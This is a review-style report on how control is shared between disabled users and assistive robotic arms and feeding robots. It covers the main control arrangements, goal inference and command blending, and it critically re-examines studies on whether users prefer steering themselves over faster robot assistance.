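# Why users of assistive robots want to keep control, and what makes them accept help

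## Assistive robots and the ways of sharing control

An assistive robot is a machine that helps a disabled person carry out physical tasks. Examples include feeding robots, powered exoskeletons and mobile robots that fetch things from another room. Much of the research on sharing control between a person and an assistive robot concerns the wheelchair-mounted robotic arm, a jointed arm with a gripper at the end. It attaches to a power wheelchair, and the owner usually steers it with the same joystick as the chair. The arm can do part of the steering itself and often finishes a task sooner when it does, but some users still prefer to steer it themselves.

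### The arm and its joystick

People who use assistive robotic arms have limited or no use of their own arms, often because of a spinal cord injury. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) also lists cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. People with tetraplegia, the partial or complete loss of movement and feeling in all four limbs and the trunk, rank arm and hand function above walking, according to *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* (2025).

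Owners mostly use a robotic arm for small, frequent tasks. Spittel and colleagues (2024), in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, surveyed 14 people with ALS who had one on their wheelchair. Ten used it every day and the other four several times a week. More than 70% used it to handle objects, serve drinks, press buttons, and reach their own body, for instance to scratch an itch or put on glasses, but none used it to prepare meals.

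The Jaco, an arm from the Canadian company Kinova, weighs 5.7 kg and lifts up to 1.5 kg. Petrich, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living*, put the price of such arms at $20,000 to $35,000 and the number in everyday use at a few hundred, while the US Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that about 150,000 Americans could benefit from one. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports that many users have successfully adopted the Jaco, but that few research systems have been used repeatedly in homes. Most of what researchers know about shared steering therefore comes from laboratories, where a failed grasp has no serious consequences.

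The arm is hard to drive because it has seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, while an ordinary joystick has two. The gripper moves along three axes (forward and back, left and right, up and down), rotates in three ways (roll, pitch and yaw), and opens and closes its fingers. The standard solution is to have the joystick control one or two of these movements at a time and give the user a button to change which ones, an action called a mode switch.

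Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, used a typical layout with four modes. The first moved the gripper horizontally, the second raised or lowered it and rolled the wrist, the third controlled the wrist's pitch and yaw, and the fourth opened and closed the fingers. With this layout, a person taking a cup from a table moves the gripper across to the cup, switches modes to lower the gripper, switches again to level the wrist, and switches a third time to close the fingers. Lifting the cup takes another switch, as does every correction in a dimension that the current mode doesn't control.

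Controlling the gripper is harder for someone who cannot use a joystick. Sip-and-puff switches, which respond to breath, and head arrays, which respond to head movement, are also common wheelchair controls. The versions that Nejati Javaremi and Argall tested each give only one dimension of input, so a user needs six modes to position and turn the gripper.

Operating a robotic arm by switching modes is slow. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement that mode switching takes up 17.4% of task time. It also cites an interview in which an expert user of a Kinova arm said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still describes mode switching as the current standard. In that study, 11 non-disabled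 participants did three kitchen tasks with ordinary modes, and an average trial took 112 seconds, with 11 mode switches and 53 pauses.

Wang and colleagues then changed only how the joystick axes controlled the arm, so that the gripper travelled in the direction it pointed. Average time fell significantly, to 77 seconds, as did mode switches, to about 7. The robot made no decisions about the task in either condition. So part of the burden comes from the mapping between stick and arm, which a designer can improve without taking any control away from the user.

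### Three control arrangements

In **direct teleoperation**, the user alone steers every robot motion. The joystick-and-modes scheme is direct teleoperation, no matter how well the modes are designed. In **full autonomy**, the robot carries out the task without steering from the user, who might only choose the task, for instance by tapping a picture of a cup. In **shared autonomy**, which lies between the two, the robot's motion combines commands from the user and the robot.

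Assistive robots can combine the user's commands with their own in several ways. Some systems mix the two continuously. Others divide up the dimensions of movement, so that the user positions the gripper while the robot turns it to the right angle. In others, the user and the robot take turns. In the 2025 study by Styler and colleagues, for example, the user drove the arm toward an object until a camera on the wrist recognised a printed tag. A circle then appeared on a touchscreen, and if the user tapped it, the robot did the fine part of the task and returned control to the user.

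Styler and colleagues call their system "shared control" because the user decides when the robot acts, and reserve "shared autonomy" for systems in which the software decides. Other researchers distinguish the terms differently or not at all. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace "shared control" to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to the early 1990s. They use the two terms interchangeably, as early researchers did. This report uses "shared autonomy" for both.

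"Autonomy" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in this field. Robot autonomy is how much the robot decides and does by itself, while user autonomy is a person's ability and right to direct their own life and actions. More robot autonomy may increase user autonomy, as when a robotic arm lets someone drink without calling a carer. It may also reduce it, as when the arm picks up the wrong cup and the user cannot steer it away.

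### How the robot guesses the goal and blends the commands

To help a user reach for something, a robot has to know what the user is reaching for. Users could tell it, but many systems work it out from the steering, which researchers call intent inference. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) gave an early account of this in *Assistive Teleoperation*. The robot lists the objects within reach as candidate goals. For each one, it takes the path the user has steered so far, adds the best way to finish from there, and compares the result with the best path from the start. If the user's path is a wasteful way to reach an object, that object is probably not the goal.

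Suppose two cups each stand 50 cm from where the gripper began, and the user has steered it 20 cm. The first cup is now 31 cm away and the second 45 cm. The whole trip would be 51 cm to the first cup, 1 cm longer than the direct route, and 65 cm to the second, 15 cm longer. The first cup is therefore the better guess at the user's target, and the difference between the two detours grows as the user keeps going the same way.

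Current systems also use evidence other than joystick input to infer what the user wants. The system used in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) combines joystick input with images from a camera at the end of the arm. It produces a label for the object the user seems to want, the object's location and a confidence score. Once the gripper holds something, the candidate goals become places to put it down.

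With a goal in hand, the robot can compute the command that it would give if it were driving alone. It then has two commands, its own and the user's, and needs a rule for combining them. That rule is the arbitration, and the best-known version is a weighted average:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The weight α is the assistance level, the share of the executed command that comes from the robot. α = 0 gives direct teleoperation and α = 1 gives full autonomy. Dragan and Srinivasa used this formula in 2012, and Belsare and colleagues still do. But Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted only 32 that blend inputs.

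For an example, let the first number in a command be speed to the right and the second speed forward. The user pushes the stick to the right, which is the command (1, 0). The robot has concluded that the user wants a cup straight ahead, and its command is (0, 1). With α = 0.6 the output is

0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 0.6)

and the gripper moves diagonally, more forward than right. Neither party commanded that motion. It lies about 56 degrees away from the direction in which the user is pushing, and if the robot has guessed correctly the user may welcome this. If the cup the user wants is on the right, the user now has to push against the robot.

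How the commands are blended affects what a user feels. The blended command above is also slower than either of the two it combines (its length is 0.72 rather than 1). Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, avoided this by blending only the direction and taking the speed from the joystick, except very close to the goal. Their robot also stood still whenever the user let go of the joystick. Even at α = 1, then, participants decided whether the arm moved and how fast, so they had more to do than they would under full autonomy in the ordinary sense.

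A system can hold α fixed, but many let it rise with the robot's confidence in its guess. At the start of a reach, several objects may lie in roughly the same direction, so confidence is low, α stays small and the user does nearly all the steering. As the path singles out one object, the robot contributes more, and near the end it may do most of the lining up for the grasp. Dragan and Srinivasa say that how much the robot helps should depend on how good its prediction is. Designers choose how steeply help rises with confidence, and some researchers have let users tune the curve themselves. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) also describes systems that adjust α according to how close the arm is to an obstacle.

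### Measuring performance and acceptance

Researchers judge these arrangements partly by task performance, usually measured by completion time, success rate, the number of mode switches and the amount of joystick input. Each measure depends on choices by the experimenters. Styler and colleagues (2025) counted a subtask as a success if the participant finished it within five minutes. They reported average times both for successful trials and for all trials, because the two can differ a great deal. If failures are excluded, a control method that most people fail with can look fast, because the average includes only the most skilful users.

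Other measures record users' own impressions. Researchers throughout the field use two standard questionnaires. The NASA Task Load Index covers six kinds of workload, including mental demand, effort and frustration, and the System Usability Scale converts users' ratings of ten statements about a system into a score out of 100. Researchers often add their own Likert ratings, in which people respond to a statement or question by marking a point on a scale, commonly from 1 to 7. For example, Wang and colleagues asked, "How in control of the system did you feel?"

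Acceptance is willingness to use the robot, which none of these quite measures. To measure it, researchers ask participants to rank the control methods or choose between them, or they observe whether owners keep using the device. Two instruments come from outside robotics. The Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale has 26 items, such as independence and self-esteem, and users rate how far a device has lowered or raised each one, from −3 to +3. The items are grouped into competence, adaptability and self-esteem. The Technology Acceptance Model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis proposed in the 1980s, is a theory with a questionnaire. According to the model, people intend to use a technology when they believe it will help them do things better (perceived usefulness) and take little effort (perceived ease of use), and those intentions predict actual use.

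Users' performance is only loosely related to how they experience a task, and perhaps more loosely for disabled users. Nejati Javaremi and Argall had 8 people with spinal cord injury and 12 uninjured people do everyday tasks with a robotic arm and rate the difficulty. Among the uninjured participants, rated difficulty had a correlation of 0.55 with completion time and 0.49 with the number of mode switches (1 would be a perfect correlation). In the group with spinal cord injury, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.26. All four were statistically significant, but they come from repeated trials by a small number of people.

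The studies are usually small. Hagenow and colleagues found that 41 of their 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and that the median among the rest was 10. A sample of about that size can be enough to compare completion times. Styler and colleagues calculated in advance that 12 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Studies of preference need more people. If 12 participants choose between two control methods, at least 10 have to pick the same one for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a split of seven to five could easily occur by chance.

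Engineers have good reason to concentrate on performance. If a snack can take 45 minutes, a robot that shortens it looks like an obvious improvement, and under the Technology Acceptance Model we would expect people to want it. Collier and colleagues point out that many shared autonomy systems assume users will prefer more assistance whenever it improves measures such as completion time, success rate or the number of mode switches. If that is true, a designer can set α by timing trials and has little need to ask users which arrangement they would choose.

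## What it means to keep control of a robot

Wanting to stay in control of an assistive robot can mean several things. Users may want to choose the goal (which piece of food to eat), the method (how the fork picks it up) or the timing (when the food comes to the mouth). They may want to steer the motion itself, or they may only want to be able to stop or overrule the robot. Under direct teleoperation, users have all of these kinds of control, because the robot moves only when they move the joystick. Once the robot does part of the work, they can have some kinds without the others.

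### Layers of control in a feeding robot

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a Kinova arm with a fork that they developed with two men with quadriplegia. For each bite, the arm moves above the plate and sends a live picture to a web page. The user picks a spot on the picture, the software proposes three outlines of the food there, and the user accepts one or picks again. The user thus chooses the goal, and the software then chooses the method: the angle of the fork, the direction of approach, and how the fork moves in the food and lifts out. The user controls the timing by starting each stage, but the robot plans and steers every motion. The user can pause, send back or redirect the robot at any point, and has an emergency-stop button within reach.

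The user of this robot never steers it, but may not mind. One of the two men, who for a long time had let only his mother feed him, said that if a robot fed him, "it would be me feeding me".

Users can also hand over some or all of the timing. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for a feeding robot to decide when to bring the next bite. In one, the robot delivered a bite every 45 seconds. In another, the user turned to a camera and opened their mouth, and the robot then completed the movement. The third used a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone on the throat. From one second of data at a time, the software estimated how many seconds remained until the next bite. The robot advanced if the estimate was at or below a threshold and stopped if it was above, so chewing, talking or a large head movement kept the fork still. Users could set the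 threshold on a scale from 1 (least assertive) to 5, which let them adjust how readily the robot advanced but gave them no command to request a particular bite.

When Padmanabha and colleagues took the sensor version to the homes of two disabled users, they made one change so that the robot would finish its movement once it was within 5 cm of the mouth, whatever the sensors picked up. Earlier participants had accidentally stopped the fork by opening their mouths in anticipation. The change prevented these accidental stops, but it also meant that users could no longer halt the fork in the last 5 cm by chewing or talking.

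Users can also have more or less power to overrule a robot. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025) contrasts a robot that acts only after the user agrees with one that announces what it is doing and continues unless the user objects. Asking first keeps the user aware and in control but requires more communication. Continuing by default demands less of the user but may make them feel that the robot is taking over. The user also has to object in time, which is harder for someone who operates everything through a breath switch.

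### Levels and forms of robot autonomy

Researchers have usually put robot autonomy on a single scale, an idea that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater robots. In the best-known version for robots that work with people, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) divide a task into sensing, planning and acting, and ask whether the human, the robot or both do each part. This gives ten levels, from manual work, where the human does all three parts, to full autonomy, where the robot does.

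The scale is useful for describing a system but doesn't separate the layers of control very well. "Planning" covers both choosing a bite and choosing a fork angle, which the feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues splits between the user and the software. At three neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, both parties sense, both plan and the robot acts. Two of these, shared control with human initiative and shared control with robot initiative, differ in who has the authority to take the initiative, not in who does the work.

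Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, separate the two matters. On their reading, Sheridan's levels take a robot's abilities for granted and specify who may start, end or intervene in what it does. For the abilities they propose a measure of their own, called fulfilment:

fulfilment = courses of events that reach the goal in time ÷ all courses of events the robot's program can produce

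A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds without help. One example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at or below a set temperature. Given a strong enough air conditioner and enough time, its fulfilment is 1, but the owner still sets the temperature. We therefore can't tell who is in charge of a machine just from knowing that it needs no help.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used the word "autonomy" only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those it meant how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and list five other forms:

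- intentional autonomy: how far the robot itself works toward a goal
- shared autonomy: how far human and robot are both purposefully involved
- non-deterministic autonomy: how much of the robot's behaviour its programmers left open
- cognitive autonomy: how far the robot reasons and makes decisions
- physical autonomy: how far the robot takes physical action, which depends on its freedom to move and its energy supply

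It is important to treat operational and intentional autonomy as independent. On older scales, a human contribution of 90% implies a robot contribution of 10%. But a remote-controlled robot and a swarm of drones can both require a lot from their operator, and only the drones also pursue their own goals. A robot that wanders at random needs no operator and has no goal.

More robot autonomy does not necessarily mean less human control. The feeding robot built by Nanavati and colleagues does far more by itself than a joystick-driven arm, but the user still chooses every bite. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a systematic review, classifies a robot as fully autonomous even when a person has told it to fetch food, if it carries out each action by itself. Writers on disability similarly distinguish decisional autonomy, which is deciding for oneself, from executional autonomy, which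 is carrying out the decision oneself.

This has two limits. First, Kim and colleagues measure involvement, not authority. Someone who watches a robot all day but cannot change its plan is heavily involved but has no control. Second, the trade-off disappears between layers but not always within one. When a system blends steering commands, giving the robot a larger share of the steering reduces the user's share.

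### Having control and feeling in control

Control authority is a fact about a system, and we can find out who has it by looking at what happens when the user and the robot disagree. Felt control is the user's sense of who is in control. It is usually measured by asking users, who can be wrong about the facts. To collect training data, Padmanabha and colleagues told eight people that a feeding robot was fully autonomous, when a researcher was actually moving it with a button. Afterwards, none of the eight reported having suspected that a person was controlling it.

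People can feel in control without having authority. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from users of the sensor-timed robot and of a second feeding robot, which filmed the user's face, head movements and gaze for signs of discomfort. Its software then adjusted how fast the food approached and how far from the mouth it stopped. The 26 participants, none of them disabled, could not command either robot and did not know that the robot was adapting to them. One said afterwards, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions". This participant did have influence, since reactions changed the motion, but the software determined how to interpret each reaction and how to respond.

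In the study of the sensor-timed robot, Gupta and colleagues found that people felt less in control when the robot failed to detect that they were still chewing. A few preferred opening their mouths because it was an explicit signal.

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which users have authority but feel little control. The researchers described four household robots to 21 people aged 18 to 34, who rated on a five-point scale how much agency they would feel with each. With one robot, the user would schedule the tasks and a hired professional would carry them out by remote control. Although the user would decide what this robot did, participants rated it far below a robot they would steer themselves. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of a fully autonomous robot.

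In Yang and colleagues' statistical model, the rating fell by 0.87 points when a robot acted by itself and by 2.00 when a third party was involved. These effects overlap, so the rating for the fully autonomous robot, whose manufacturer counts as the third party, fell by about 1.9 points (0.87 + 2.00 − 0.98). The rating for a robot that acted by itself after learning from the user's own demonstrations fell by only 0.87. Participants imagined the robots rather than using them, so the results show what people expect to feel.

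### Ratings, rankings, choices and continued use

Researchers who report that users "prefer" control may be relying on different kinds of evidence, which can conflict even within one experiment. Fifteen non-disabled people tried all three of Padmanabha and colleagues' timing methods. How much control they felt did not differ significantly between the sensors and opening the mouth. But when they ranked the methods without knowing which was which, 13 of the 15 put the sensors first for eating alone, and 10 did for eating in company. Opening the mouth generally ranked last, below even the 45-second timer, which the user could not influence. Participants said that opening the mouth disrupted conversation, and they rated it as more work than using the sensors.

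Ratings after use show roughly how strongly people felt that a method had a particular quality. They don't show which method people would choose, because that depends on how much the quality matters to them compared with everything else, so someone can give a method the top rating for control and still not want it.

**Rankings** require people to do that weighing. But they don't show the size of the gap, so a narrow favourite and an overwhelming one look the same, and they depend on which other methods are on the list. Everyone eating alone found that the timer delivered food at least slightly late. A faster timer might have ranked higher, although Padmanabha and colleagues point out that it still wouldn't respond to how long someone chews. The people ranking the methods were aged 19 to 28, could normally feed themselves, and tried each method three times for each ranking.

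Some rankings and choices are even weaker evidence because they are hypothetical. Yang and colleagues' participants ranked robots based on descriptions and a short general video. The people in the face-reading robot study had tried the robot, but none of them needed its help, so they could only say which version they would continue with if they did.

**Choices made during use** affect what the person then experiences, if only for one meal. Of the two disabled people who used the sensor-timed robot at home, a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury chose the least assertive setting and a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive. Both were happy with the timing. She had tried three settings before choosing, but he had tried only one, so his choice shows that the least assertive setting suited him, not that he would have disliked the others. Users can also choose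 only from what the experimenter offers. These two could adjust how the robot timed their bites, but the session did not include the manual triggers they had used in an earlier study.

Continued use at home is the best evidence that a robot is worth the trouble, but it is weak evidence of why people use it. One man used Nanavati and colleagues' robot for ten meals over five days at home, but he had helped design it and is a co-author of the paper. Abandonment is just as hard to interpret. Of the commercial feeding robots that Nanavati and colleagues list from the last two decades, manufacturers have discontinued all but two, Obi and Neater Eater. The suggested reasons are failed pick-ups, dropped food and neck strain, which have more to do with reliability and comfort than with who was in control. Most of the people with ALS in the survey of robotic arm owners used the device every day, but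 that doesn't show that they like controlling it themselves. They may have had no other way to operate it, and a survey of owners leaves out people who gave theirs up.

In some studies each participant tries every control method, and in others separate groups try one method each. The second design is weak evidence about preference, because no participant has compared the methods. Someone who has only steered the arm and someone who has only had assistance may both rate their satisfaction 6 out of 7, but we can't infer from those scores which method either person would choose after trying both.

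A study that compares separate groups also needs a larger difference to get a significant result than one in which every participant tries both methods. Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5. If 16 participants are split into two groups of eight, the group averages have to differ by about 1.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. If all 16 try both methods, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, a difference of 0.8 points is enough.

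Even a significant difference between groups can favor the method that most people like less. If seven out of ten people would rate steering one point above assistance and the other three would rate it four points below, assistance would score half a point higher on average, although most of the ten prefer to steer. A study in which everyone tries both methods can reveal this, because it records the difference between each person's two ratings.

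When each participant tries every method, the order can affect the results, because people get better with practice and judge each method against the one before. Researchers usually deal with this by varying the order between participants, as Padmanabha and colleagues did.

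## Studies in which users preferred control to better performance

The idea that users will give up performance to keep control comes largely from two sets of experiments in the 2010s. In one, people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm over three weeks. In the other, non-disabled people tried several ways of sharing the steering with a robot. Both support the idea somewhat, but less than their main results suggest.

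### Manual and automatic control after spinal cord injury

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) reported the spinal cord study. (Dae-Jin Kim, the first author, is not the Kim who co-wrote the taxonomy of robot autonomy.) The ten participants had injuries in the neck region of the spinal cord. They were 41 years old on average and had lived with the injury for about 17 years. Most could not pick up any of the six test objects unaided. The robot was a MANUS, a commercial arm with six joints and a gripper, and it stood next to the participant's wheelchair. The researchers had added a camera and touch sensors to it.

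The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two control modes. The manual group moved and turned the gripper with on-screen buttons, which is direct teleoperation. The automatic group clicked on an object in the camera image, and the robot moved to the object and grasped it. This was full autonomy, although users still chose the object and sometimes had to re-aim the camera first.

Each participant had one session a week, lasting one to two hours. An occupational therapist helped directly in the first week and only supervised after that. Participants fetched household items, such as a small cereal box and a remote control, from a shelf at countertop height or one 15 cm above the floor. The software recorded the time and the number of clicks. At the end, participants filled in a modified version of the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale, which runs from −3 to +3.

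Kim and colleagues expected the group with the quicker and easier controls to be more satisfied, but on average it was slightly less satisfied. The table gives each group's average score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Scale | Manual group | Automatic group | Manual minus automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 (0.45) | 1.97 (0.60) | +0.21 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 (0.22) | 2.13 (0.81) | +0.57 |
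| Self-esteem | 1.70 (0.29) | 1.90 (0.77) | −0.20 |
| Mean of the three | 2.19 (0.22) | 2.00 (0.67) | +0.19 |

The 2010 paper gives no significance test for these differences. Assuming five people in each group, the overall averages would have to differ by roughly 0.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. They differ by 0.19, which gives a p-value of about 0.6. The largest difference, in adaptability, is not significant either (p is about 0.2). Self-esteem differed in the opposite direction, although we would expect it to show the benefit of control if people like steering the arm because it feels like an achievement.

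The questionnaire is also an indirect measure of preference. Its questions are about how a device has affected someone's life, so participants were mainly comparing the arm with having no arm. Both groups gave the arm high scores, which is unsurprising when most of them couldn't otherwise pick anything up. Nobody had to say which control mode they preferred. The exit interview included a question about whether participants had been able to use both modes and how the two compared, but Kim and colleagues report no such comparisons. They do say that users thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy and were also satisfied with being in charge during manual operation.

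### Was automatic control faster?

Published accounts of the study differ on whether the automatic mode was faster. The 2010 paper reports that it was. In the journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) report that the two modes had comparable completion times at the end of the study. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) call the times indistinguishable in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*.

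The accounts can be reconciled with the more detailed results in *Clinical Activities*, a web page from Kim's Assistive Robotics Lab at the University of Central Florida. The automatic group was significantly faster over the three weeks as a whole, but its times barely changed from week to week because they depended mostly on the robot. The manual group got much faster with practice. The groups' times did not differ significantly for objects at countertop height, but automatic control was faster for objects near the floor because manual users had to line up a gripper that often blocked their view of the object.

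By the end, manual users were losing little or no time on average, but they were still doing much more work. Kim's slides, *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients*, plot clicks on an axis that runs to 50, with a separate axis from 4 to 8 that appears to be for the automatic group. The study is therefore better evidence about effort than about speed. Javdani's doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (2017), similarly cites it as a case where users tended to prefer full control when performance was equal.

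The significance tests for time and clicks are also flawed. Kim and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired measurements, such as two scores from the same person, but their groups contained different people. For clicks, they report Z = −7.96. Ten people cannot produce a value that extreme, so the researchers must have counted each trial as an independent observation, although every participant did many trials. The difference in clicks is so large that it would probably remain significant in a better analysis, but the difference in time might not.

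### Satisfaction when the robot does badly

Kim and colleagues also found that needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (r = −0.90), but only weakly in the manual group (r = −0.30). The pattern was similar for completion time, with correlations of −0.70 in the automatic group and −0.10 in the manual group. They concluded that users are less tolerant of a decline in the robot's performance than of a decline in their own.

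This result would be important if it held up, because an automatic system would have to work very well just to satisfy users as much as manual control does. The lines that Kim and colleagues fitted to the two groups cross near the automatic system's best performance, so a user for whom the automation worked well was about as satisfied as a typical manual user. Everyone else in the automatic group was less satisfied.

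But the pattern has other possible explanations. According to Kim's slides, the automatic interface was not as fast and convenient as its users had expected. They may simply have been disappointed, as they would have been with any product that was supposed to do a job in one click and didn't. An extra click is also just one more small movement among dozens for a manual user, whereas an automatic user may be clicking again because the robot missed.

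The statistical evidence is also weak. Of the four correlations, only the −0.90 is significant. With five people per group, the difference between −0.90 and −0.30 is not significant (p is about 0.25), and one unusual participant could change either figure greatly. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it came from only ten people and needed a test in which the same person experiences both kinds of failure.

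### Helping before the goal is known

The experiments by Javdani and colleagues came closer to such a test, because each participant used every control method. The researchers were mainly interested in a weakness of systems that help only once they can predict the user's goal with confidence. When objects are close together, these systems offer little help for most of the trip.

Their alternative is a robot that helps with all the likely goals at once. For each motion it could make, the robot estimates how much work would remain for each goal, and weights that cost by the probability that the user has this goal in mind:

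expected cost of a motion = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × remaining cost of reaching it)

It then makes the motion with the lowest expected cost. Suppose two bites of food lie 30 cm ahead of a fork, one 5 cm to the left and the other 5 cm to the right, and the user is equally likely to want either. Moving 1 cm forward brings the fork about 0.99 cm closer to both. Moving 1 cm to the left brings it 0.15 cm closer to one bite and takes it 0.18 cm further from the other. So the robot moves forward, whereas a system that waits for a confident prediction would stay still.

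The method is called hindsight optimization because the robot plans as though it will learn the true goal right after its next move. This assumption is false, but it makes the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second. With this method, the arm starts helping the user move much earlier than it would under blending that depends on confidence.

### The grasping study

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) first reported the grasping study, in which ten people picked up objects using both the new method and the older kind of blending. Participants finished faster and with less joystick input with the new method, but they felt less in control. Their overall ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

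On average, participants leaned toward the older method, which helped them less, but the difference was not significant. With ten people choosing between two methods, a simple count reaches significance only if at least nine choose the same one. The study could therefore have missed even a fairly strong preference for less help, but it also can't rule out that participants were evenly divided and the lean was due to chance. Both methods were forms of shared autonomy, so participants could only choose between more and less assistance.

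### The feeding study

In the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues compared direct teleoperation, blending, the new method and full autonomy. The 23 non-disabled participants used a robotic arm to pick up bites of food with a fork.

Blending did badly in this task because the bites were close together. According to Javdani's thesis, it assisted only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence needed to start. With the new method, people reached their goals faster and with less effort. They said the help was most useful at the beginning, when the robot turned the fork and brought it near the food, because that was the slowest part to do manually.

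Participants again felt less in control as the robot did more. But this time they preferred the new method to both blending and direct teleoperation, even though it made them feel less in control. Citing these two experiments as evidence that users prefer control would be misleading without mentioning that the larger one suggests the opposite. Javdani doesn't claim that people also preferred the new method to full autonomy, so we can't tell from this result whether they still wanted to do some of the steering when they had this much help.

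Participants objected to help they hadn't wanted. One complained that the robot helped them toward a marshmallow when they wanted something else. This complaint is predictable for a system that helps with every likely goal at once, since some of its help always goes toward food the user has not chosen.

The researchers also looked at what people said when a trial failed. Of the eight participants who had a failure under full autonomy, five commented on the algorithm. Of the nineteen who had a failure under direct teleoperation, only two commented on their own performance. More people failed when they steered the arm themselves, but they were more likely to find fault when the robot was steering.

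This resembles the lower tolerance for robot error that Kim and colleagues described, and it comes from people who had tried both arrangements. A difference this large would have a p-value of about 0.01 if the 27 cases came from 27 different people, but the study recruited only 23, so at least four must be in both counts. The counts also include only what people chose to mention, and someone who dropped a marshmallow may have known whose fault it was without telling the experimenter.

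### A larger test online

Javdani's thesis includes another experiment, with a larger sample but a much simpler task. Fifty-five people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, moved a simulated robot across a grid to a target. As with a real arm and joystick, they had to switch modes, here between left-right and up-down movement. Each switch delayed them by 0.8 seconds. The system could help only by switching modes for them.

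Participants completed the task without help and with two versions of the assistance. One version predicted the user's goal as though people steer the same way with or without help. The other learned how people change their behaviour when they are helped. A score proportional to the delays users experienced averaged 35.7 without help, 18.8 with the simpler version and 18.1 with the version that learned.

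People felt less in control when the robot helped, even though it never moved on its own. The difference from unassisted steering was significant for the version that learned (p = 0.005) but not for the simpler one. Yet the user and the system switched modes at the same moment, undoing each other's action, significantly less often with the version that learned than with the simpler one. So these clashes don't seem to explain why people felt less in control.

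Participants recognised that both versions made them faster, but it is less clear that they liked them more. The thesis reports that ratings of wanting and liking the system differed significantly between methods, but it doesn't say which method did better, and its chart marks no pair of methods as significantly different on either question. Halving the time or effort a task took did not obviously make people want to use the system more.

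### Wheelchair users making popcorn

The clearest case of people preferring control despite much worse performance comes from a 2024 study by Styler and colleagues. They tested ten power wheelchair users who had never used a robotic arm. Each participant tried both manual and assisted control, a comparison missing from Kim's study.

Participants had to make popcorn by dispensing kernels into a cup, pouring them into a jug and putting the lid on. In the first round, they drove the robot arm toward a tagged object and tapped a touchscreen, and the robot then did the fine work. In the second round, they did everything with the joystick. In a third, exploratory round, they could use the joystick and ask for help with any action. A researcher sitting next to them played the part of the software by moving the arm with a game controller.

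Manual control was worse by nearly every measure of performance. It took an average of 940 seconds and about 165 mode switches, compared with 328 seconds and 17 switches for the touchscreen version. Nine of the ten participants placed the lid at the first attempt with the robot's help, but only three did so under manual control. Manual control was also significantly more mentally demanding, although usability ratings did not differ significantly.

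Seven participants preferred the joystick, three preferred help on request, and none preferred the touchscreen version. Those who preferred the joystick said it gave them a sense of independence and accomplishment. If participants had chosen among the three at random, seven or more would have picked the joystick only about 2% of the time. But the seven-to-three split between the joystick and some form of help could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that most users would rather have the joystick than help.

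This group may also have been unusually keen on the joystick. Styler and colleagues recruited them at the National Veterans Wheelchair Games, which attract competitive and outgoing people. Most had far better use of their arms than people who own robotic arms. On a questionnaire with a maximum score of 128, nine of the ten scored 64 or more, while current owners have a median of 5. Seven needed little or no help to feed themselves. One participant said a friend with a higher-level injury might benefit more from autonomous control.

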